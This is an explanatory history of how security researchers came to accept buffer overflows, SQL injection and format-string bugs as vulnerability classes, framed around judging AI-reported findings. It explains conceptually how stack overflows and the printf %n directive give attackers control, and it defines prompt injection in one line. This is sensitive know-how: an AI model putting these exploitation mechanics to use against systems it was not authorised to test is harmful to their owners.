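# How security communities came to accept new classes of vulnerability, and what this means for checking AI findings

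## What a class of vulnerability is and how one comes to be accepted

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone break a rule the system should enforce, for example by reading another customer's records or running programs on someone else's machine. Most vulnerabilities reported each year are examples of kinds that specialists have known for decades. Sometimes, though, someone describes a flaw that fits no existing category, and whoever receives the report has to decide whether it is a discovery or a mistake. This has happened several times since the 1970s. One case was format-string bugs, in which ordinary programs obey formatting instructions typed in by a user. Another was speculative-execution flaws, made public in 2018, in which processors leak secrets through work they do on a guess and then discard. AI systems now look for flaws too, and the people who check their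 reports face the same decision.

### The vocabulary, in a small hotel

A night porter at a hotel desk works through a pile of paper slips. The manager writes some of them ("take the laundry down at two"). Guests write others, on forms with a box for a name and a box for a message. Under the hotel's rules, guests may get only the key to their own room.

A bug is any mistake in how a system works, and a vulnerability is a bug that someone can use to get access they shouldn't have. If a hotel porter misspells guests' names, that is only a bug, because it doesn't let anyone into the wrong room. A porter who never checks who wrote the slips in the message box creates a vulnerability, because a guest can write "give the bearer the key to room 12" and the porter will hand over the key.

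The broken rule need not be written down. CVE, the public list that gives each known vulnerability an identifier, covers violations of an "explicit or implicit security policy", in the words of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). According to MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, the policy is usually implicit and has to be inferred from the code or the programmer's assumptions. Two competent people can therefore agree on everything the porter did and still disagree about whether it was a vulnerability, because they lack a shared threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do and what the system must protect.

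The porter also handles breakfast orders, wake-up calls and luggage tickets. Each form has a box for guests to write in, and each will carry a forged order just as well. These flaws make up a vulnerability class, a group that shares one underlying cause, so that knowing the cause helps people find and prevent the rest. MITRE has a similar idea in its "base weakness", a description detailed enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the problem, and its own example is the format-string bug. (Confusingly, MITRE keeps the phrase "class weakness" for something broader and vaguer. A vulnerability class in the sense used here is closer to the base weakness.)

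Instead of redesigning every form, the manager tells the porter to obey only slips in her own handwriting. This is a mitigation, because it blocks the whole class without changing the individual forms. A guest then takes the manager's old notes from the wastebasket, cuts them up and pastes together a new order that is entirely in her handwriting. The guest has found an exploitation technique, a general way of turning a vulnerability into control or stolen data. The underlying flaw remains, since the porter still acts on slips that guests plant in the pile.

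A demonstration is a working proof of concept that shows the claimed effect on a real system, so a diagram of how the trick should work does not count. Here, a guest would, with the manager's consent, try the trick on the real porter on an ordinary night and come back with the key.

### Data, instructions and the return address

Several of the later cases depend on the fact that computer memory stores both data, such as a customer's name, and instructions as numbers, and nothing in a number marks it as one or the other. The processor treats whatever is at the memory address it has reached as an instruction and carries it out.

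Programs consist of functions, pieces of code that each do one job. When one function calls another, the program must record where to resume afterwards. On most machines, it stores the address of the instruction after the call, known as the return address, in an area of memory called the stack, where the newest item goes on top. The called function also keeps some of its working data on the stack, often including space for text received from outside the program. When the function finishes, the processor fetches the return address and continues from there.

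In the hotel, the porter stops doing the laundry to copy out a guest's message. He first writes himself a note ("go back to step 7"), then copies the message onto the paper beside it. The message is too long for the space, and he keeps writing over his own note. When he finishes, he looks at the note to see what to do next and follows the guest's words that have replaced it.

Christey and Harris (2009), in *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory*, work through a ten-line web guestbook program that has this fault. An over-long input overflows into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who can exploit the overflow may get the machine to run code that is not in the program's source. They count at least ten weaknesses in the ten lines, including a format-string bug.

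In many vulnerability classes, an outsider's data ends up where the system expects an instruction. In the hardware cases, secrets often leak out instead, through timing or some other side effect that nobody had thought of as output.

### Three kinds of novelty

People call a finding "new" in three quite different senses, and the evidence they should ask for differs with the sense.

Most new findings are instances of a known class, such as another hotel form with a careless box. There are many of them. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that CVE disclosures for 2026 had passed 100,000 by the middle of November. An instance may be serious, but people can believe it without revising their idea of what is possible.

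A new technique for exploiting a known class takes more to accept. The cut-up notes in the hotel example correspond to return-oriented programming (ROP), in which an attacker strings together fragments of a program's own code instead of adding new code. Such a technique changes how much harm the old mistakes can do and can defeat a mitigation people relied on, but it doesn't give programmers a new kind of mistake to look for.

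A new class of vulnerability is the hardest to accept because it turns behaviour that people considered harmless, or had never considered, into a flaw, often in many products at once. Suppose a hotel porter saves time by taking a guest's envelope out of the safe before checking the guest's name, and puts it back if the name is wrong. This seems to break no rule, since the guest leaves with nothing. But a guest who notices which drawer is now slightly open has learned something, and every hotel whose porters take this shortcut has the same problem. Speculative execution vulnerabilities were roughly this kind of surprise.

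Whether a vulnerability belongs to an old class or a new one depends partly on the level at which it is described. Christey and Harris describe a program that tries to give up its special privileges but doesn't check that it succeeded. This is correctly described either at the code level as an unchecked function result, which is a very common mistake, or at the application level as a failure to drop privileges, which has a separate catalogue entry. Anyone who claims to have found a new class therefore has to name the cause that earlier categories would not have led people to look for.

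### Who decides

No single body decides whether a class of vulnerability is real. A report usually goes first to the vendor that sells the product or, in open-source software, to a maintainer, who is responsible for the project and judges reports about it. Vendors and maintainers know best what the product should do, but they also face the consequences of admitting that it does something else.

Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a public mailing list, in November 1993, partly because many vendors were leaving reported flaws unfixed. Its policy was to publish vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded. In *FROM THE MODERATOR*, Chasin (1994) scolded members for drifting off topic and restated the list's purpose as detailed discussion of Unix security holes, "what they are, how to exploit, and what ...". The list then had about 2,000 members, and by February 2000 more than 40,000. Because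 posters gave details, any reader with the right machine could test a claim and reply, which made Bugtraq a rough form of public review. The list fell silent in early 2021 and reopened in August 2026 under a new owner. According to the announcement (Bugtraq, 2026), the vulnerability databases contained more than 120,000 references to the list and its website.

Academic conferences such as the USENIX Security Symposium and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy work more slowly. Reviewers read a full paper and ask how it differs from earlier work, a process that suits general techniques and whole classes better than single bugs. They mostly judge the written argument, though some conferences now have a separate committee that reruns the paper's code.

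Catalogues of flaws came later, and in the 1990s every security product had its own, with no way to match entries across them. In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, Mann and Christey (1999) found one flaw in a file-sharing system listed under three different names in three sources. When they searched for flaws in the same system, one database returned 20 results and another returned 4, while a scanning tool listed 13 tests. Christey later recalled, in Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009), that a tool advertising 400 vulnerabilities covered about as many distinct problems as one advertising 200.

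Mann and Christey's proposed remedy was to give each vulnerability a unique name and a short description, and to leave classification for later. They argued that security was at the stage chemistry had been at before the periodic table. Lavoisier and his colleagues could list 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev published a system that explained how elements relate, and the list was useful in the meantime. Mann and Christey expected to get some names wrong, as zoologists had when they took the Kodiak bear and the grizzly for separate species. A flaw that fits no category can get a CVE number under this design, because assigning a number does not require agreement on what kind of flaw it is.

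Mann and Christey presented the idea for the CVE list at a workshop at Purdue University in January 1999, and the list opened to the public that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. Originally, a problem had a placeholder "candidate" number until an editorial board gave it a CVE name, as the CVE Program explained that December. Today several kinds of organisation assign CVE numbers, including many vendors that number flaws in their own products.

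CWE, the public catalogue of types of weakness, provided the classification that CVE had put off. MITRE, the non-profit company that created both, sorted about 1,500 real CVE entries into 290 types in 2005 and released the first version of CWE in 2006, according to its *History*. By MITRE's account, the 2005 draft included an index of examples that were hard to classify.

### Four marks of acceptance

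Acceptance is a change of opinion, but it leaves evidence that an outsider can look up and date. Four kinds of evidence are useful for comparing cases: a demonstration on a real system, reproduction by people with no stake in the claim, a name or catalogue entry, and a defence that someone pays for.

The demonstration has to run on a system people use, in a configuration they would plausibly choose. Doubters often dispute whether the necessary conditions ever occur in practice, and a program written to be vulnerable can show only that the idea is coherent.

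Independent reproduction matters because people who repeat their own experiments tend to repeat their own mistakes. The most convincing confirmation comes from someone who would gain nothing if the claim were true, or who would prefer it to be false, such as an engineer at the affected vendor. Confirmation from a company selling a fix is weak evidence. Bugtraq made independent reproduction quick for software that anyone could install, but hardware takes longer and costs more to test.

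A name shows that other people need to talk about the thing, though a researcher can invent one overnight. Catalogue entries are stronger evidence, but they differ in what they establish. A CVE number means that an authorised organisation judged a particular flaw to be real. A vendor's own admission makes a number much easier to get, because under the CVE Program's rules the other organisations should agree when a supplier finds that its product is vulnerable. The quality of CVE data also varies. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that the US government's cybersecurity agency published a plan in September 2026 to improve the data as the volume surged, and that outside experts were sceptical of the plan.

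A new CWE entry is better evidence for a new class because it records a shared cause, but it tends to come late. CWE added hardware weaknesses only in 2020, two years after the speculative-execution flaws became public. Neither catalogue helps much with exploitation techniques. The CVE Program does not normally count bypassing an imperfect mitigation as a vulnerability, so a technique can be famous for years without its own CVE number. For ROP and related techniques, the name has to serve as the evidence instead.

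Devoting resources to a defence is the mark of acceptance that is hardest to fake. Organisations may spend money, accept slower programs, redesign chips or commit months of engineers' time. A vendor that makes its own product slower to block an attack shows that it takes the attack seriously, whatever it says publicly. But organisations can act out of fear as well as evidence, and they do buy useless defences, so this mark is most convincing when the others are already present.

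All four marks measure acceptance, and a class can be real for years before any of them appears. The historical cases can show how long acceptance took and what finally brought it about.

### Why doubt comes first

Rejected reports leave little public trace, so nobody can say exactly how often a surprising claim turns out to be wrong. The familiar ways of being wrong are partly covered by the CVE Program's rules. Some reports describe odd behaviour that has no effect on security. Others assume the attacker already has enough power to defeat the system's security, such as physical access to the processor, or rely on an authorised user having changed a well-documented setting. In the hotel example, this is like a guest showing that anyone with the master key can open room 12. Whether such a report counts depends on the threat model. If a product claims to resist an attacker who has physical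 possession of it, a physical attack on that defence does count.

The other reason for doubt is that when few reports are right, even a careful reader can accept more false ones than true ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 reports of a new class are right, and that a reader accepts nine in ten of the right ones and one in ten of the wrong ones. That reader accepts 18 true reports and 98 false ones, so about 84 per cent of what they believe is false. Now suppose the reader instead requires a demonstration that only one in 200 wrong reports could pass. If the same 18 true reports pass, only about 5 false ones do, so most of what the reader accepts is true even though their own judgement hasn't improved.

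Checking a claim has its own risks. The Full Disclosure mailing list, which started in 2002 as a rival to Bugtraq, generally does not verify posts. Nmap's *Fulldisclosure* page warns that running a posted attack program "can be disastrous".

Doubt can also fail in a less obvious way. Christey and Harris observed that innovations can go unnoticed because people misdiagnose them as a common issue. During triage, when reports are first sorted into those worth investigating and those to reject, the quickest way to handle a strange report is to file it under the nearest familiar heading. If the product already handles that kind of issue, or everybody considers it harmless, the report is closed, possibly without anyone realizing that it described something new.

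## Buffer overflows and SQL injection, 1972 to 1999

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data, and a buffer overflow happens when the program copies in more than the buffer can hold. The excess overwrites the memory that follows, which on the stack may include the return address, where the processor should resume when the current function ends. Buffer overflows were the first class of software vulnerability to become widely known. The second was SQL injection, in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database and the database runs part of it as a command.

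### A paragraph in an Air Force report

By the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and it asked a panel how to make that safe. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) included an appendix on how to break into computers of the time. One unnamed operating system did not properly check addresses when it moved small amounts of data between a user's part of memory and its own, so a user could overwrite parts of the operating system. Anderson wrote that this flaw "can be used to inject code into the monitor", the core of the operating system, and so to take control of the machine.

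In *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack cites this passage as proof that people understood the stack-smashing overflow by 1972. That slightly overstates the passage, whose example involves an unchecked address but no over-long input or return address. Anderson came closer a few pages later, when he listed "overwriting an array with file data beyond the array boundary" among the possible ways into a Honeywell time-sharing system. Its operators had already removed the features this method needed, and the attackers got in through a different flaw.

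For the next sixteen years this knowledge had little effect, probably more because of how the report presented the problem than because of secrecy. Shostack counts the delay among the harms of secrecy, but the Air Force had approved the report for public release and a government office distributed copies. The report covered the flaw in one paragraph under the heading "Incomplete Parameter Checking", so the flaw had no name of its own to look up. Anderson blamed the size of operating systems and the number of people who wrote them, and he wanted the Air Force to develop new ones around a small security core. A programmer who read this in 1975 would not have learned of any habit to change. The computer time that fixes required mattered too. Anderson wrote that a neighbouring flaw, which let users read what earlier users had left in memory, had a very simple fix, but that most users were unwilling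 to give up the computer time it needed.

The report's threat model also did not apply to most programmers' work. It assumed an attacker who already had permission to write programs on a shared machine, rather than a stranger typing too much into a small utility. Kletnieks (2006), in *Morris worm*, recalled that good programmers of the time knew to check their inputs, but their reason was that a clumsy user might otherwise crash the program. Kletnieks wrote this eighteen years after the worm changed people's minds.

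### The worm of November 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) got loose on the Internet. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* reports that it spread to thousands of computers and disrupted them for many days. His retrospective, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, calls it the first major network-wide attack.

Robert Morris, a graduate student, had given the worm several ways to break into machines. One used fingerd, a small program that reported who was using a machine. It read each request with gets, a standard function in the C programming language that copies in a line of text without checking whether it fits. According to *Advanced exploitation of buffer overflow*, a French history of the subject, fingerd had room for 512 bytes and the worm sent 536. The surplus replaced the return address, so the processor carried out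 instructions contained in the request.

The worm showed that the threat was real, because it worked on ordinary machines in their everyday configuration and needed no account on any of them. Its victims also had a copy to take apart, so they could quickly confirm for themselves how it worked. According to a chronology that Kletnieks quotes, the fingerd attack was still unexplained some hours into the outbreak, until Ed Wang of Berkeley worked it out at around eight in the morning. The episode led to the founding of CERT, a US centre that collects reports of vulnerabilities and publishes advisories.

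Many programmers drew a rather narrow lesson from the worm. According to the C FAQ, a list of answers for C programmers, people usually mention the worm when they discuss the drawbacks of gets. But gets was one of a family of functions that wrote to memory without checking that there was room, and experienced programmers who knew this kept using them.

People on the discussion network Usenet argued instead about whether different hardware would have stopped the attack. In *Insecure hardware* (1988), Rahul Dhesi doubted that keeping code and data in separate memory would have done so, since the stack holds return addresses as well as data. Another programmer replied that separation would have helped, though a similar attack might still have been possible. Both were partly right, since separation blocks code injected as data, but attackers later got around it with return-oriented programming,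 which uses overwritten return addresses to run code already in memory.

### One web server, many overflows

More than six years later the same mistake turned up in a popular early web server, written at the US supercomputing centre NCSA. On 13 February 1995 Thomas Lopatic, of the University of Munich, wrote on Bugtraq that an over-long request could make the server run commands. Huddleston (1995), in *NCSA httpd 1.3 exploit script has been posted*, forwarded the message to a web security list the same evening. Lopatic compared the bug to the one in fingerd. He had tried his attack on his own group's server, where it only created a file named GOTCHA.

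Official responses came quickly. CERT published *NCSA HTTP Daemon for UNIX Vulnerability* (1995) four days later. CIAC, the US Energy Department's computer incident team, explained that an intruder could cause an overflow and "push arbitrary instructions onto the program stack". NCSA (1995) published a patch that changed one function. A Bugtraq reader called Kevin praised full disclosure.

Lopatic (1995), in *Re: NCSA httpd 1.3*, warned that the patch fixed only one overflow and that at least one other dangerous one remained. He proposed limiting the length of incoming requests instead of repairing every routine. Hayes (1995), in the same thread, asked for text-handling functions that were safe by design.

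In April, Phillips (1995), in *Still security holes in NCSA httpd 1.3R*, complained that NCSA was still calling its patch sufficient. He traced another path by which up to 8,192 characters could reach a buffer meant for 256. NCSA had declined to enlarge all the small buffers because the server would have run short of memory. Phillips agreed with that decision, but it left the hole open. Nobody in these messages doubted that an overflow could give an attacker control of a machine. NCSA had accepted the individual bug but was slow to accept the class, since it didn't look for the same mistake in the rest of its code.

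### The tutorial and the canary

Lopatic's program was for one make of computer, and adapting it took expertise. According to *Advanced exploitation of buffer overflow*, Mudge, a member of the Boston hacker group L0pht, wrote the first general text on exploiting overflows at the end of 1995. A year later, Aleph One (1996) published *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit* in the online magazine Phrack, and it became the standard reference. He defined every term, drew the stack and built up the attack from small examples. Aleph One was Elias Levy, who also moderated Bugtraq.

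"Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" opens with a slang-dictionary entry for "smash the stack". According to the entry, writing past the end of an array can make a program jump to "a random address", and programmers avoid one similar phrase because "this is never done intentionally". The rest of the article explains how to do it deliberately. The entry is probably the best surviving evidence of the older belief, which Kletnieks remembered, that overflows were accidents with unpredictable results.

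Overflows were already increasing when the tutorial appeared. Aleph One began it by remarking on a large increase over the previous few months, and he named six examples. Crispin Cowan, who led the work on an early defence, later gave the tutorial more of the credit. Cowan's talk *StackGuard* describes overflow attacks as known but not widely used before the tutorial and rampant after it. The tutorial probably did speed up the rise, because it gave anyone who could read some machine code a method for testing whether an unchecked copy in a program was exploitable, which had previously taken a specialist.

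The article also gave defenders a reason to stop dealing with overflows one at a time. Public discussion of general protections, previously rare, grew quickly, and Shostack credits the article with getting defences built into compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions.

StackGuard, which Cowan's Immunix project presented in 1998, was a defence of this kind. It makes a function put a known value, called a canary, next to the return address and check it before returning. An overflow that runs along the stack has to overwrite the canary before it reaches the return address, so the program stops if the value has changed. In the hotel example, the porter would draw a small mark beside his note "go back to step 7" and stop if a guest's message had run over the mark. The programmer doesn't need to know that the bug exists. *Existence of Stack Overflow Vulnerabilities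 in Well-known Open Source Projects* (2019) cites earlier work that found StackGuard highly effective, with no loss of compatibility or performance. However, StackGuard protects only the return address, and an attacker can still make the program stop.

By the end of the 1990s, buffer overflows were widely accepted as a serious class of vulnerability. *Buffer Overflows*, by Cowan, Wagle and colleagues, called them "the vulnerability of the decade" in its subtitle. The problem continued into the next decade, and CERT's first six advisories of 2002 all described buffer overflows. *DualGuard* (2026) is a recent attempt at memory protection that also covers speculative execution.

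### "Completely theoretical"

Researchers in the 1990s complained that vendors called a flaw theoretical until somebody exploited it. The L0pht turned this complaint into a slogan. On its web page, it quoted Microsoft as saying "That vulnerability is completely theoretical" and replied underneath, "L0pht, Making the theoretical practical since 1992."

Jericho (2017), in *That Vulnerability is "Theoretical"!*, tried to identify the vulnerability Microsoft had meant but could not. A former member of the group remembered a spokesperson's remark and an exploit the group wrote in response. He and others guessed at various flaws in Windows networking. The group had formed in 1992, and he dated the slogan to about 1995. Microsoft's statement is therefore known only from the group's own retelling.

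Jericho also collected a story about overflows. Mudge published an attack on version 8.7.5 of the mail program Sendmail, with a comment saying that Sendmail's author, Eric Allman, had told him "to my face" that this version had no overflows. When asked about it in 2017, Mudge said the conversation took place at a conference in Texas and connected it with an earlier version. Only Mudge's account is on record. Even in that account, Allman was saying that one release of his own program had no overflows, which is different from denying that overflows matter.

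One source from the time does show a vendor doubting the L0pht. CMP Media's *Boston Hackers Post on Web Site Easy-to-Use Program* (1997) reported that April on L0phtCrack, a program that recovered passwords from Windows NT networks. The program needed administrator privileges, but the group promised that the next version would not. Mike Nash, a marketing director at Microsoft, called this "a pretty significant claim that's unsubstantiated". He was right at the time, because the new version was not yet public.

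In July 1997, a message to Bugtraq signed by Mudge mocked a magazine's estimate that breaking Windows passwords would take about 5,000 years (L0pht, 1997). Windows was still sending an old form of each password over the network, which treated fourteen characters as two separate halves of seven. Guessing the two halves separately takes far less work than guessing all fourteen characters together. The message pointed readers to a free program, with source code, that showed the weakness in practice.

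The L0pht's best-received demonstration was mild. *'Microsoft Was Freaking Out'* (Fisher, 2018), an oral history, quotes one member of the group as saying that vendors early on "wouldn't do anything" about reported flaws. Another member, Weld Pond, describes an overflow in the browser Internet Explorer 4, which the group demonstrated with a web page that only locked up a visitor's computer. The finder had also published the full exploit. Microsoft then asked for advance notice of future flaws and offered to have a patch ready before the group published. The members have a reputation to protect, but Microsoft would probably not have made the offer they describe if it had considered the flaw imaginary.

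### SQL injection

Microsoft gave a similarly dismissive answer to an early report of SQL injection, at least according to the man who published it. Many websites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. In the 1990s, a site's program would often paste a visitor's text straight into a prewritten SQL command. If the visitor typed a name, the database looked it up. If the visitor also typed some SQL, the database ran that too, because nothing in the command separated the visitor's text from the programmer's.

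A hacker known as rain forest puppy described SQL injection in Phrack on 25 December 1998, at the end of a long list of faults in Windows web software. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) refers to piggybacking commands and does not use the phrase "SQL injection". A colleague had already told Microsoft. Rain forest puppy found the company's answer hilarious and paraphrased it as "what you're about to read is not a problem", but did not print the reply itself.

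Microsoft may have had a case that the fault lay with the careless programs other people wrote for their websites, since its database accepted several commands at once by design. That defence would have been weaker for one of Microsoft's own formats for database pages, which, as rain.forest.puppy pointed out, gave site owners no way to check the input. He advised people to stop using that format.

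He had tested only one database, Microsoft SQL Server 6.5, and he asked readers to find out whether Oracle, Informix and others had the same problem. He advised programmers to check that numeric input was a number, neutralise any quotation marks and, best of all, send the visitor's input to the database separately from the command. Programmers could make these changes right away, whereas Anderson had recommended a new kind of operating system.

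*NT ODBC Remote Compromise* (Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, May 1999) described the cause in general terms, as a program's failure to escape special characters in data that it puts into an SQL query. That description applies to any database and any website. *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, February 2000) then demonstrated the problem with a break-in at a well-known site for security specialists.

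Apart from Microsoft's reported reply, there is little sign that anyone disbelieved the reports of SQL injection. Most people hadn't heard of it. Litchfield wrote in *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages* in 2001 that the flaw was still "all too common" and blamed poor understanding or complete ignorance. Eventually *SQL Injection*, a document on Microsoft's website, introduced it to developers as a common technique. The name became so well established that people later adapted it for prompt injection, in which an AI model follows instructions hidden in the text it reads.

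### An attempt to measure the delay

Elovici and Rokach (2014), in *Reaction to New Security Threat Class*, tried to measure how quickly researchers and companies respond to a new kind of threat. They chose five with distinctive names:

- phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up passwords
- SQL injection
- botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers
- distributed denial of service (DDoS), in which many machines flood a target
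- advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are long, targeted intrusions by well-funded groups

In May 2013 the study searched eleven bibliographic databases for these names in publications from 1990 to 2012. It found 146,282 records, or 72,221 without duplicates. It then looked for the year each threat first appeared in a report, a professional article, a scientific paper and a patent application.

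| Threat class | First report | First professional article | First scientific paper | First patent application | Years from report to patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT | 2006 | 2008 | 2008 | 2008 | 2 |
| Botnet | 1999 | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 | 5 |
| DDoS | 1999 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2 |
| Phishing | 1987 | 1988 | 1988 | 2004 | 17 |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 1998 | 1998 | 2004 | 6 |

From these dates Elovici and Rokach concluded that the first scientific paper usually comes within a year and that industry takes one to six years to file a patent. They assumed at least another year from patent to product, and estimated that no effective product against a new class of threat is available for two to three years.

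The first conclusion fits four of the five rows. The range for patents fits the table poorly, since every lag is longer than one year and the lag for phishing is seventeen. The paper's text dates phishing to 1996 instead of 1987, but that still leaves a lag of eight years. The median lag is five years, so adding a year for the product would make the typical gap about six years, double the upper estimate. The paper also concludes that scientists react faster than the professional community, but the scientific paper doesn't come first in any row.

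The SQL injection dates are also unreliable. The text dates the first report to 1996 and the table dates it to 1998, but both cite the same article by rain forest puppy. That article came out on 25 December 1998, so a scientific paper responding to it in the same year would have had to appear within six days.

Even with better dates, the study would offer little evidence about how people accept new classes of vulnerability, because SQL injection is the only one on its list. Phishing works by deceiving people, botnets and DDoS are ways of using already hijacked computers, and an APT is a style of attack that may use any available flaw. Patents are also a poor measure of defences, since an inventor can patent something that doesn't work and a good defence may never be patented. The remedies for SQL injection appeared in the same article as the flaw, six years before the first patent application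 in the table.

Elovici and Rokach acknowledged that they had no reliable figures for the damage each threat did, and that a threat may exist long before anyone names it, as AIDS did. For buffer overflows, the result would depend on the starting date. StackGuard came 26 years after Anderson's report, ten years after the worm and two years after Aleph One's tutorial.

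## Format-string bugs, 1989 to 2001

A format-string bug lets a user's text act as formatting instructions. Programmers had been writing such bugs for years, and some knew that one could crash a program. Hardly anyone treated these bugs as a security problem until June 2000, when an attack on a popular file server showed that one could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Within weeks, people were finding the same mistake in many other programs.

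### A missing argument

C programs usually print text with `printf` or a related function. The programmer gives `printf` a format string and a list of values. The format string is ordinary text mixed with directives, which begin with a percent sign. `printf` copies the ordinary text to the output. When it reaches a directive, such as `%d` for a number or `%s` for text, it takes the next value and prints that instead. For example, the format string "You have %d messages" with the value 3 prints "You have 3 messages".

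`printf` has no way to count the values passed to it. *FormatGuard* (Cowan, Barringer and colleagues, 2001) explained that C checks neither the number of values nor their type. Each directive makes `printf` take whatever comes next on the stack, even if the programmer passed no value for it.

To print a visitor's name, the programmer should write `printf("%s", name)`, which prints the name unchanged. Many wrote `printf(name)` instead. Newsham (2000) pointed out in *Format String Attacks* that the short form saves six characters. It gives the same result for any name without a percent sign, but if the name contains directives, `printf` carries them out.

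Most directives only read, so an attacker might use them to see parts of the program's memory or make it crash. The exception is `%n`, which writes the number of characters printed so far to a memory address taken from the list of values. A programmer might use it to find out where on a line a word ended. An outsider who controls the format can influence the number and the address, and so can change almost any value in the program's memory, including a return address. Cowan and colleagues therefore considered these bugs as dangerous as buffer overflows.

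C's `printf` function prints a format string, replacing each specifier in it, such as `%x`, with the next argument. If a program uses a user's input as the format string, the user can include specifiers that have no matching arguments, and `printf` then prints other data from the program's memory that the user should never see. A rarely used specifier, `%n`, writes the number of characters printed so far to the address given by the next argument, which lets an attacker change the program's memory.

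### The C shell, 1989

A researcher at the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a telephone line one night when a rainstorm added stray characters to what he typed. The characters crashed programs he had expected to be reliable. To find out how common such crashes were, Miller, Fredriksen and So wrote a program called fuzz that produced random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities on several versions of Unix. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989) reports that about a quarter to a third of the utilities crashed or hung on each fully tested system.

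One of these was the C shell, a program many people used to type commands. A user could repeat an earlier command by typing the beginning of it. If no earlier command matched, the shell put the user's text into an error message and passed the message to `printf` as the format. Random text crashed the shell on one kind of machine, and an input the researchers wrote by hand made most versions print spaces seemingly without end. Miller and colleagues explained the cause correctly and recommended a simpler printing routine. They called the bug one of their most interesting and classified it under "Interaction Effects".

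In June, Cousins (1989) reported the bug on Usenet in *A tiny bug in Csh which could be quite painful* and credited the Wisconsin researchers. He had reproduced the endless spaces on almost every machine he could access, and he saw that the shell's error message "can be interpreted as a format". He did not mention security either.

The Wisconsin group did consider security, noting that one of the other bugs they found came from the same programming practice that had let in the Internet worm, and that overflowing an input buffer was a potential security hole. But it was reasonable to classify what they had seen as a reliability problem. A user who crashed their own C shell harmed only themselves, and the researchers counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, so a test that silently changed its memory would have counted as a success.

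Some programmers repaired similar mistakes in the 1990s. In July 2000 Kris Kennaway wrote that developers of the FreeBSD operating system had fixed one in 1996, and the programmer D. J. Bernstein wrote that he had identified the same flaw in 1996. In *ftpd and setproctitle()*, de Raadt (2000) recalled that OpenBSD's developers had checked its `printf` calls about three years earlier. These are later recollections, and none of the three mentioned warning the public at the time.

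### Twillman's two messages

Tymm Twillman found a format-string bug while reading the source code of ProFTPD, a program for transferring files over the Internet. On 17 September 1999 he posted a fix to Bugtraq that added `"%s"` to a single line (Twillman 1999, *proftpd 1.2.0pre6 patch*). "Amazing how much these little things matter," he wrote. The faulty line already limited the length of its output, the usual precaution against buffer overflows, so a reviewer looking for overflows would probably have approved it.

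Three days later Twillman published the attack in *Exploit for proftpd 1.2.0pre6*. He had tested it on a standard installation of Red Hat Linux 6.0. It used `%n` to overwrite the place where ProFTPD recorded which user it was serving, and anyone with an ordinary account could then easily become root, the user who controls the whole machine. In principle, the attack would also have got past StackGuard, the best defence of the day, because StackGuard's canary guards the return address, which the attack did not touch.

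Very little happened in public for the next nine months. The Bugtraq archive lists Twillman's message in the middle of a discussion about "fixing all buffer overflows", to which StackGuard's Crispin Cowan contributed the same day. Twillman wrote of "argument attacks" in one dense paragraph about one program, ProFTPD. He didn't tell readers to look for the mistake elsewhere, so anyone with no interest in ProFTPD had little reason to study the message.

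According to Cowan and colleagues, others wrote a few more exploits for format-string bugs but did not release them immediately. One of these, an attack on the file server wu-ftpd, was dated 15 October 1999 and marked "VERY PRIVATE VERSION. DO NOT DISTRIBUTE." If the date is right, the exploit existed less than four weeks after Twillman's message.

### "This is NOT buffer overflow attack"

The private exploit reached Bugtraq on 22 June 2000, in a thread titled *WuFTPD: Providing remote root since at least 1994*. Washington University's FTP server was widely used, and many installations accepted anonymous users by default, which let an attacker become root without an account. CERT/CC, the US centre set up after the worm, concluded that the flaw had apparently been in the program since 1993.

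The cause was public within a day. Argamal (2000), in *ftpd*, traced a visitor's command through two of the server's files to the point where it became the format string. Software vendors took longer to recognize it. Bernhard Rosenkraenzer of Red Hat quickly posted a patch that limited the length of various pieces of text, but warned that he had not verified it because the exploit had never worked for him. Daniel Jacobowitz, a Debian developer, answered that the changes "don't apply to the problem" and posted a patch that added `"%s"` to four calls.

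Red Hat's advisory included the right fix but called the flaw a "buffer overrun" and the fix "bounds checking". Przemyslaw Frasunek, posting from a FreeBSD address in Poland, objected. "I say it loudly: THIS IS NOT BUFFER OVERFLOW ATTACK," he wrote. The same morning he corrected Conectiva, a Brazilian Linux vendor that had also announced a buffer overflow. Conectiva was by then on its second update because the first had not fixed the problem.

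The wrong label was understandable, because the exploit ended as usual with the attacker's code running as root. But it wasted time, at least at Red Hat, where the first patch addressed a problem that didn't exist. Other contributors to the thread kept discussing lengths for a week. Lars Mathiesen explained what the C standard required `snprintf`, a length-limited version of `printf`, to do at the end of a text, and Alan Rosenthal showed how easily programmers miscount the size of a buffer. Both discussions were sensible but had little to do with the hole in wu-ftpd.

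On 29 June Eric Hines reported that every published version of the wu-ftpd exploit had failed for him, even after repairs, and asked, "Do we know for sure the thing even exists". Two people replied on 1 July. Argamal suspected Hines's version of the standard C library, because older versions crashed when printing very wide numbers. Newsham also recorded this fault that September. The other, scut of the hacker group TESO, said that two of the exploits worked "after some fiddling". He added that some copies of wu-ftpd were safe because they had been built with a formatting function that lacked `%n`, though he admitted he had checked this while drunk at three in the morning. Hines could test both explanations himself.

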